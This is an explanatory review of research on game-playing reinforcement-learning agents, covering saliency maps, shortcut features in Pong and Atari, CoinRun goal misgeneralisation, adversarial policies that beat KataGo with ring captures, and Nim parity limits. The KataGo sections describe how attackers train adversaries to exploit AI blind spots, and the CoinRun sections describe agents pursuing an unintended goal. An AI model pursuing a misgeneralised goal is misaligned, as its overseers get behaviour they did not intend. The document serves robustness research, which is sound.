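Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could change any part of the game's state.

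The first was that a Breakout agent recognises tunnels and aims at them. If so, moving the bricks sideways should move the salient area with the tunnel and leave it about as strong. Instead, moving the bricks left made the tunnel less salient, and moving them right made it more salient. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency map therefore depended on where the tunnel was as well as whether there was one. But the experiment compared saliency maps and not the agent's shots, so it doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels in some places.

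In Amidar, the player travels along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, running each version 50 times. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, so it probably relied on the display. The game is deterministic, so an agent can use the score to judge how far it has got along a familiar route.

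The saliency of the score display stayed much the same in all four versions, although they harmed the agent's play to different degrees. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. A saliency map could suggest that the score mattered, but not how much changing it would harm the agent's play.

The third explanation, which had seemed clear from watching the saliency maps, was that Amidar enemies become more salient as they get closer. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and saliency were significantly correlated for two of the five enemies, but in opposite directions. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then testing these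 by experiment.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered an unexpected habit in Pong agents by building agents whose decisions people can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). These agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects with properties such as position and size. They calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, and a small network learns from reward to choose moves based on these relations. The researchers then convert the network into a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a move. In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right if the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away.

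In Pong, the tree's moves depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball's height with a short delay, so in ordinary games its paddle's height is over 99% correlated with the ball's. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to track.

To test whether other agents also relied on seeing the opponent, Delfosse and colleagues made it invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary agents that learned from pixels fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the pixel agents had marked the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible choice, but the maps did not show that the agents could not play without seeing the opponent.

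The agents never saw a screen without the opponent during training, so they may have done worse against an invisible opponent only because the screen was unfamiliar. A second version of Pong, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), makes that explanation less likely, because agents also did worse in it even though all the objects remained visible. In this version, a program keeps resetting the opponent's position in the game's memory whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The opponent therefore stands still, and its paddle no longer reveals the ball's height when the agent needs to know it.

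Delfosse and colleagues then trained agents without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, often by returning steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach. Agents therefore didn't need to see the opponent's paddle to play well. Earlier agents had used it as a convenient substitute for the ball.

### Shapley values

*Shapley values* offer a more formal way to divide the credit for an output among features. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For $n$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

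$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $C$ is a subset without feature $i$, $|C|$ is the number of features in $C$, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known. The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much feature $i$ changes the output when it joins.

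Suppose a Pong agent has two features, the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. Its probability of moving up is 0.4 if neither is known, 0.5 if only the ball is known, 0.7 if only the paddle is known, and 0.9 if both are known. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders. The ball adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The paddle adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.5, the full increase from 0.4 to 0.9.

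A network cannot run with a feature missing, so researchers have to decide what "unknown" means. One method keeps the known features fixed and averages the network's output over matching states from the agent's own games. This avoids impossible combinations of features, but it can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose the network uses only the height of the opponent's paddle, but the ball is always at the same height. Knowing either height then reveals the other, so the probability is 0.9 whether the ball, the paddle or both are known. Whichever feature is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25, even though the network ignores the ball. Shapley values calculated this way could not have exposed the problem in Pong.

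Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used this definition in *ReShap* for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man from the screen. Thousands of pixels have far too many subsets to evaluate one by one, so the researchers used a network to reduce the screen to 16 numbers, which have 65,536 subsets. They then calculated the average size of each number's Shapley value over states from 1,000 games per agent.

They also trained simpler models to copy each agent's moves from the same 16 numbers. The decision trees scored almost exactly as much as the two agents that varied their moves, which were trained with the algorithms DQN and PPO. *Logistic regression*, which calculates a separate weighted sum for each move, reached 87.1% of the DQN agent's score and 74.1% of the PPO agent's. *Linear regression* reached 41.9% and 64.3%. It calculates one number and rounds it to the nearest move number, so it treats moves 6 and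 7 as similar only because they are adjacent in the list. A third agent always chose the same move, so every model copied it perfectly and its Shapley values were negligible.

In one state, the PPO tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, then chooses move 7. These steps are easy to follow, but nobody knows whether feature 13 represents a ghost, a corridor or a mixture of things. Qian and colleagues leave interpreting the features to future work. The Shapley values rank the 16 features by influence but don't show which objects on the screen matter.

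A decision tree that copies an agent well may use different features from the agent. In ordinary Pong games, a tree could follow the ball and still copy an agent that follows the opponent's paddle. Choosing mostly the same moves as the agent doesn't guarantee a similar reward either. In the spacecraft-landing game LunarLander, a tree chose the same move as the DQN agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. Logistic regression matched the agent in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of its reward.

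### Atari games made easier

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a collection of the same name, made up of Atari games that researchers alter by changing values in the game's memory as it runs. The collection started with 50 variations of 16 games and had more than 224 variations of over 33 games by 2025. In one variation, the cars in Freeway stand still while the player's chicken crosses the road. Others change an object's colour or move the shields in Space Invaders sideways by as little as one pixel.

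Blüml and colleagues used mostly easier variations because a drop in score on a harder game could reflect the difficulty. They compared scores after subtracting a random agent's score on the same version. For example, if an agent beats the random agent by 1,000 points in the original and by 400 in the variation, its performance has dropped by 60%.

Every type of agent did worse on average across about 30 variations of 17 games. Blüml and colleagues then compared agents with about 130 people on one variation of each of 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. Human scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The most robust pixel agent, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15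 games, but its average score across the larger set of variations remained above the human expert level.

These figures exaggerate the difference between people and agents in ordinary use. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often a simplification causes problems. In addition, people always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, which probably explains some of their improvement.

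Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This is plausible, but a lower score in a modified game does not show which feature is responsible. An agent that has only ever seen moving cars may respond badly to stationary ones even if it tracks every car correctly. In Kangaroo, the aim is to rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys for points. Removing the monkeys also removes those points, so the score could drop for that reason alone. The Pong experiments are more informative because they separate the ball from one other feature that agents could track instead.

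### Object features in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies, lava and spinning saws to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates a new layout for each level. For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network on CoinRun. To measure how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the network's predicted value, they increased the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and added up each activation's effect. They then grouped these contributions into features using non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that McGrath and colleagues applied to AlphaZero.

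The third of the network's five convolutional layers had features that detected coins, saws, walls and enemies moving left. To test two of them, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the feature. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures:

| Network | Hit a saw | Hit an enemy moving left | Hit an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
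| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased collisions with the object that the feature seemed to detect, which is strong evidence that the network uses both features. The increase in the last column may be smaller because enemies can change direction. Making saws invisible caused far more failures than removing the saw feature, so the network must have other ways to detect saws.

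Interpretable features appeared only when the network had trained on many different levels. Hilton and colleagues trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
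| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took and to use irrelevant background objects to track its progress. With thousands of training levels, memorising the background is less useful than detecting saws and enemies.

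The judgements of interpretability were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues consider the link between varied training and interpretable features highly unproven. The scores on new levels are stronger evidence that training on varied levels leads to features that work more widely.

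### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun. When the coin was moved, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran right, past the coin, to the wall at the end of the level. This failure, in which agents keep their learned abilities but use them to pursue the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

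The agents could not have learned from the reward which goal was right. If the designers had instead given 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, then in every training level the agents would have received the same 10 points at the same moment. The learning rule uses only the screens, moves and rewards, so with the same random numbers it would have produced exactly the same weights. No amount of extra training on such levels could have distinguished the two goals.

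Langosco and colleagues think the agents learned "move right" because it was easier than "move to the coin". Moving right is useful throughout a level, but the coin comes into view only near the end.

An agent can also collect a moved coin by accident, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, so its higher rate may reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than partial learning of the right goal.

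Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's value prediction had become linked to the wall at the end of the level, while its policy had learned to move right. Across 950 images, the predicted value was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When they let the agent pass through the wall, the predicted value was highest just before it, but the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

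This differs from the network that Hilton and colleagues studied, which had a coin feature that usually raised the predicted value. In one frame, the network wrongly detected a coin in a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall, and the value rose from 95% to 98%. The two studies used different networks and slightly different versions of the game. Hilton and colleagues point out that long walls and coins both appear at the end of every level, so a network can divide the credit between them in many ways without changing its predictions on ordinary levels. For example, if the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the coin and the wall could each add 1, or the coin could add 3 and the wall subtract 1.

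Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had relied more on colour than on shape, even though the training reward favoured neither.

An agent can learn to pursue the wrong feature even when that feature doesn't perfectly match the rewarded one. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and received reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. Some even tried to reach the keys displayed in their inventory at the top of the screen.

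### Varied levels and object lists

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test levels. An agent that ran past the coin in those training levels missed the reward, so reaching the end of the level no longer guaranteed it. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further. The layouts and enemies had already varied, but that could not help while the coin was always at the right-hand end.

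The training levels don't have to include every possible position, but how much variety is enough depends on the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level coped with coins anywhere. But in the maze game with the cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the top-right corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

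If designers cannot collect rewards in varied levels, agents may still be able to learn from the screens alone. *CoinRun* tested an algorithm called ACE, which kept training on levels with moved coins without reward information from those levels. The study reports that the resulting agent pursued the correct goal.

Blüml and colleagues found that agents using object lists were insensitive to changes of colour, as expected, but many still did much worse when objects behaved differently. Decision-tree SCoBots were the most robust, with an average drop of about 20% across the larger set of variations. In the comparison with people, the SCoBots lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

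Unlike pixel agents, these agents also never had to find the objects on the screen, because their lists came from the game's memory. To test whether the agents needed such accurate lists, Delfosse and colleagues left out objects 5% of the time and added random errors to their positions. Versions that used a neural network instead of a tree still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. However, a list can also leave out something important, such as the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man. And the researchers could fix the problem in Pong by removing the opponent's paddle only because they already knew that the agents relied on it.

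## Opponents trained to find what Go programs misjudge

Researchers studying a Go program, unlike those in the Pong experiments, may not know which feature to hide or change. They can instead train a second agent to find positions that the program misjudges.

### Training one agent only to beat another

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo. They took its strongest network from mid-2022 (the victim), froze its weights, and trained a much smaller network (the adversary) in games against it. The method resembles AlphaZero's, with three changes:

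- The adversary learns only from its own moves, because it has no reason to imitate the victim.
- During its tree search, the adversary uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need its weights.
- The adversary starts with random weights and would lose every game against a strong victim. It therefore plays early, weak versions of KataGo first. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to stronger versions and then to versions that search more.

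Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed too and won under the scoring rules in use. After KataGo's last move, its value head still gave KataGo more than a 99.5% chance of winning.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate. The adversary won by a different method, which involves how Go players capture stones.

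### How a ring of stones dies

Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines of the board form a group and share their liberties. A player captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is *alive*. It is normally safe for the rest of the game because the opponent cannot fill both eyes at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is *dead*, and players often leave it on the board and move elsewhere.

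The adversary first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the few stones inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the entire ring.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10 and could have saved its ring of stones at any time until move 189. Its estimate typically stays above 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose, and often drops sharply one move before the capture.

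The adversary is a weak Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on the online server KGS after more than 2,300 games. It beats KataGo only because it has learned to produce positions that KataGo misjudges.

### More search, other programs and human players

Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, which are roughly the simulations it runs for each move. These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing restriction:

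| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two win rates are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, but they leave little doubt that the attack works against very deep search.

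Search helps KataGo when it reaches far enough ahead to find the capture, so a successful adversary has to make the loss unavoidable before the search can find it. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, an early version of the adversary made the capture an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. For the final version against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

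Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

People can use the method too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other players have since used rings to beat several other programs. The weakness therefore does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones that fools one particular network.

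### Why a network might misjudge a ring

Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. Information spreads through the layers from stone to stone, and in a ring it can come back to where it started without the network detecting the repetition.

A simple counting rule shows how this could happen. Suppose each stone passes a total to the next stone in both directions, adding its own liberties to whatever has arrived from behind. In a straight line of 12 stones with two liberties, the totals stop at the ends, and every stone gets the correct count of two. In a ring of 12 stones with two liberties, the totals keep circulating. After 12 steps, a stone with no liberties of its own has received both liberties from each side, so its count is four. After 24 steps its count is eight, and the group appears safe.

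KataGo's inputs already include liberty counts, so it would not need to work out the current number this way. If it does count repeatedly, it may be misjudging something less direct, such as how many liberties the group could gain later.

Wang and colleagues tested whether rings themselves cause the problem by making pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the ring but didn't affect which groups were alive or dead or what the best move was, and it barely changed the score. In one pair built by hand and another from a real game, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, so the ring itself evidently affects the network's evaluation.

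In layer 26 of the network's roughly 40 layers, the activations of two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. Changing a stone had no such effect on these channels when the ring was already broken elsewhere. Training on ring positions and breaking the ring changed these channels in similar ways.

These channels are clearly related to the failure, but the comparison doesn't test Wu's explanation, because any faulty rule for rings could produce activations that change when a ring closes. Wang and colleagues did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed. Copying the channels' values from the broken ring into the complete one would test whether the network uses them. To test for repeated counting, researchers could add one liberty to each position. If the network counts a complete ring's liberties several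 times, the extra liberty should have a larger effect there than in the position with the broken ring.

Wu also proposed that convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring points at each step, lead the network to learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive. Researchers could test this by training a network with a different architecture.

### Retraining and a new architecture

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

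Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. They published the final version of their study in 2025. The table gives the results of attackers trained against each defended program, with the original attack for comparison:

| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's training computation, relative to the program's |
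|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

Between the December and May versions, Wu added positions from two of the new attackers to KataGo's training. One attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May version with a larger, oblong ring.

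The attacker that had won 91% of its games relied on the rule against repeating an earlier board position, not on rings. It set up positions where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture without breaking that rule. KataGo's inputs mark the moves the rule forbids, so the network had the information it needed.

For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. With enough search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but it still lost often to the next adversary. A separate attacker used 5% of the defended program's training computation and had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder.

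Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutional layers caused the weakness by training a transformer, whose attention steps reach the whole board, from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. An adversary trained further against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This further training took less computation than training the transformer, but still a large share of that amount, partly because the transformer's own training was short.

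The failure therefore does not require convolutional layers. The transformer could still have learned a local rule, and it had the same inputs and nearly the same self-play method as KataGo. It also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot will not exploit it. If both players wrongly rate a ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so the results of their games never correct the mistake.

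### A missing feature or unfamiliar positions?

These failures may mean that KataGo has no general feature for whether a group is safe, only separate rules for familiar shapes. It may instead have a general feature that fails on rings because they hardly ever came up in its own games.

The paired positions favour the second reading. Breaking the ring sharply changes KataGo's evaluation even though the group is just as safe, which suggests that the network's usual way of judging groups fails specifically when a group forms a ring. KataGo's success against ordinary opponents also suggests that it judges most groups well, but a large enough collection of separate rules could do so too.

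The retraining results are harder to explain if KataGo had a general feature and only lacked examples. KataGo trained on ring positions for well over a year, but attackers kept finding new rings that it misjudged. These rings are much the same to human players, and someone who can defend against one can probably defend against them all.

However, a win rate of 75% doesn't measure the share of rings that KataGo misjudges, because an attacker looks for whatever mistakes remain. Against the December 2023 version, one attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining had reduced the range of rings that worked. KataGo may have learned to judge many rings correctly and still lose to the few it misjudges.

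A program can also win more often without being any better at judging when its groups are in danger. At one stage of the original attack, an early version of KataGo held up better than later ones. Wang and colleagues think this was because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its group.

A fairer test would use ring positions that no attacker had selected, varying the ring's length, its place on the board, its liberties and the stones inside it, and pair each with a matching position where the ring is broken. Researchers could retrain KataGo on some of these shapes and test it on the rest. If its errors disappeared on all the shapes at once, retraining would probably have corrected one general feature. If they disappeared only on the shapes it had practised, it would more likely have learned separate rules.

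Editing activations could test the same question without retraining. Researchers would first look for a quantity in the activations that tracks the safety of ordinary groups and check that changing it changes KataGo's evaluation. They would then set it to the correct value in ring positions. If the same kind of edit corrected KataGo's judgement for every shape of ring, the network would have a general safety feature that it computes wrongly for rings. If each shape needed a different edit, that would suggest separate rules.

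## Learned evaluations checked against solved games

In a solved game, researchers can check an agent's judgement of any position against the correct result. Full-sized Go is unsolved, so nobody can count the positions that KataGo misjudges. For a few solved games, the feature that decides the result is also known from theory, so researchers can test whether an agent has learned that feature or only something that correlates with it in the agent's own games.

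### Nim and the nim-sum

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game of fifteen counters is a related game with a single heap.

The feature that decides Nim is the *nim-sum*. To calculate it, write the size of each heap in binary. Then, for each column, write 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, this gives:

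| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1011 in binary, or 11.

Under perfect play, the player to move loses if the nim-sum is zero and wins otherwise. Every move changes at least one binary digit of exactly one heap, so a move from a nim-sum of zero always makes it nonzero. From any nonzero nim-sum, some move makes it zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who always leaves a nim-sum of zero eventually takes the last counter.

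In the example, only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the 8s column, so the winning move has to come from that heap. The player must also change the heap's digits in the 2s and 1s columns. Changing all three digits turns 1001 into 0010, or 2, so the only winning move is to take 7 counters.

Nim is an *impartial* game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. Chess is *partisan* because each player can move only their own pieces. According to the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's *Grundy number*, and the player to move loses if that number is zero.

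### Why parity gives a learner so little to go on

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, meaning it shows whether a count is odd or even. Suppose an input has two bits, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common. The number of 1s is odd for 01 and 10, so the parity is odd half the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1. The same is true of the second bit. Neither bit alone predicts the parity, although the two together determine it.

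Knowing nineteen of twenty random bits gives no information about the parity of all twenty. Each input appears with as many good results as bad ones, so the changes that gradient-based learning makes to its weight cancel out.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) contrasts Nim with chess and Go. If part of a chessboard is hidden, the rest usually gives some idea of who is winning. If the heaps in Nim have random sizes from 0 to 15 and one heap is hidden, all 16 nim-sums are equally likely, whatever the other heaps contain. Zhou and Riis call this property statistical neutrality.

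The cancellation is exact only if all combinations are equally common. Suppose 00 makes up 40% of the inputs, 11 makes up 10%, and 01 and 10 make up 25% each. The parity is then odd 71% of the time when the first bit is 1 and 38% of the time when it is 0. Self-play produces uneven mixtures like this, so an agent may get some signal from single heaps, but that signal depends on the games it played and could mislead it in others.

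Self-play also produces wrong labels. When a player makes a mistake in a winning position and loses, that position is labeled a loss. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network no better than chance at determining the parity of moderately long inputs.

### Ratings rise while accuracy falls

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger games add heaps of 11 and 13. (Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) announced the study's publication in the journal *Machine Learning* that March.)

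The network was an LSTM, which processes its input one number at a time and updates a memory at each step. The memory had 128 units and fed both a policy head and a value head. The input had a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each one removed and a −1 between heaps. A full heap of 9 was a row of nine 1s, so the network had to learn any feature resembling a binary digit.

Zhou and Riis measured the value head's accuracy by checking whether its prediction was positive for winning positions and negative for losing ones. They used every position of the five-heap game and 10,000 random positions of each larger game. The last column of this table comes from counting the positions with a nim-sum of zero, not from their study.

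| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value accuracy | Positions that are winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | near 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare these accuracies with the 50% expected from random guessing, but most Nim positions are winning. A network that labelled every position a win would match theirs with five heaps and, if the random samples had the usual mix of winning and losing positions, do much better with six or seven. The 90% is therefore weak evidence that the five-heap network had learned to recognise a nim-sum of zero. Separate accuracies for winning and losing positions would be more informative. The seven-heap result is easier to interpret, because a value head that is right only half the time has learned almost nothing that holds across the game.

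The policy head showed a similar decline. With five heaps, its preferred move was correct far more often than a random move, but with seven it was correct hardly more often.

The five-heap agent's Elo rating rose quickly and the six-heap agent's more slowly, while the seven-heap agent's rose until about the 420th round of training and then levelled off. Zhou and Riis calculated these ratings from games against each agent's earlier versions. An agent can beat its earlier versions by memorising common positions, or by handling short endgames that the search can work out, without learning the rule that decides the game.

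### A winning move that the search never finds

At the start of the five-heap game, the trained policy assigns 97.9% probability to the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. If the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of 7, the second player faces heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the position in the worked example. A well-trained agent would rarely make that first move, so the agent probably met this position mostly early in training or through random variation in its games.

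Here the policy assigns a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of 9, which leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1. The opponent can then win by taking the entire heap of 3. The right move is to take seven counters.

Zhou and Riis ran the search for longer and longer to see whether it would correct the policy. After 65,536 simulations, the winning move had received one visit (0.0015%). After more than four million, it had received about nine (0.00021%). Four million simulations is over a thousand for every possible position in the game, and a program that worked backwards from the end would have solved the whole game with far less computation.

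The policy's low probability for the winning move explains why the search was slow to try it, but not why the search rarely tried it again. The value head correctly rated the position after the policy's favourite move as nearly lost, and the search gave the next three moves at most a 12.5% chance of winning. If the search had scored the winning move correctly on its first visit, it would have visited that move repeatedly. The value head therefore probably also misjudged the position after the winning move.

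In a six-heap position (1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10 counters), the search did find the winning move, which was to take all 10 counters from the last heap. The policy again favoured a losing move, but gave it a probability of only 47.4%. The winning move received 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after four million.

At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy gives nearly equal probabilities to all moves, and the value head rates all the resulting positions close to zero. The search then has almost nothing to guide it. After four million simulations, two of the three winning moves, taking 7 from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13, had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. (Zhou and Riis give the third as taking 7 from the heap of 9, but the nim-sum shows that the player has to take 3.)

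They also built a chess position whose pawns act like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy head gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. However, its value head put White's chances at 90.3% after the winning move, and the search preferred that move after visiting only three positions. Here a good value head made up for a poor policy, but one constructed position can't show how often such problems arise in chess.

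### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery to describe the difference between rising ratings and falling accuracy. A *champion* gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An *expert* finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach, including positions a champion would never allow.

Their example is a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one, say 100. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. After that, the players can only take single counters in turn, and the first player takes the last one, so a champion needs to learn just one move. An expert also has to play correctly when the heap of two is still there and, say, 37 or 58 of the single counters remain. It should take one counter from the heap of two if the number of single counters is odd and both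 if it is even, which requires solving the parity problem.

Elo ratings are an imperfect measure of whether an agent is a champion, because an agent can improve against its earlier versions and still lose to an opponent it has never played. The seven-heap agent cannot open its own game correctly, so it is not a champion despite its higher rating. KataGo also falls short of the strict definition, since its attackers beat it from an empty board. The distinction is still useful because it separates positions an agent can avoid from those it must be able to play correctly.

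### Was parity to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on the five-heap game to test whether the cause was parity or something else about self-play. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables that had a separate entry for every position. The search updated the entries for the positions it visited, and the rest of the training stayed the same.

After 500 rounds of training, the table's top-ranked move was correct in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. Zhou and Riis conclude that the training method works on this board and that trouble with parity limits the network.

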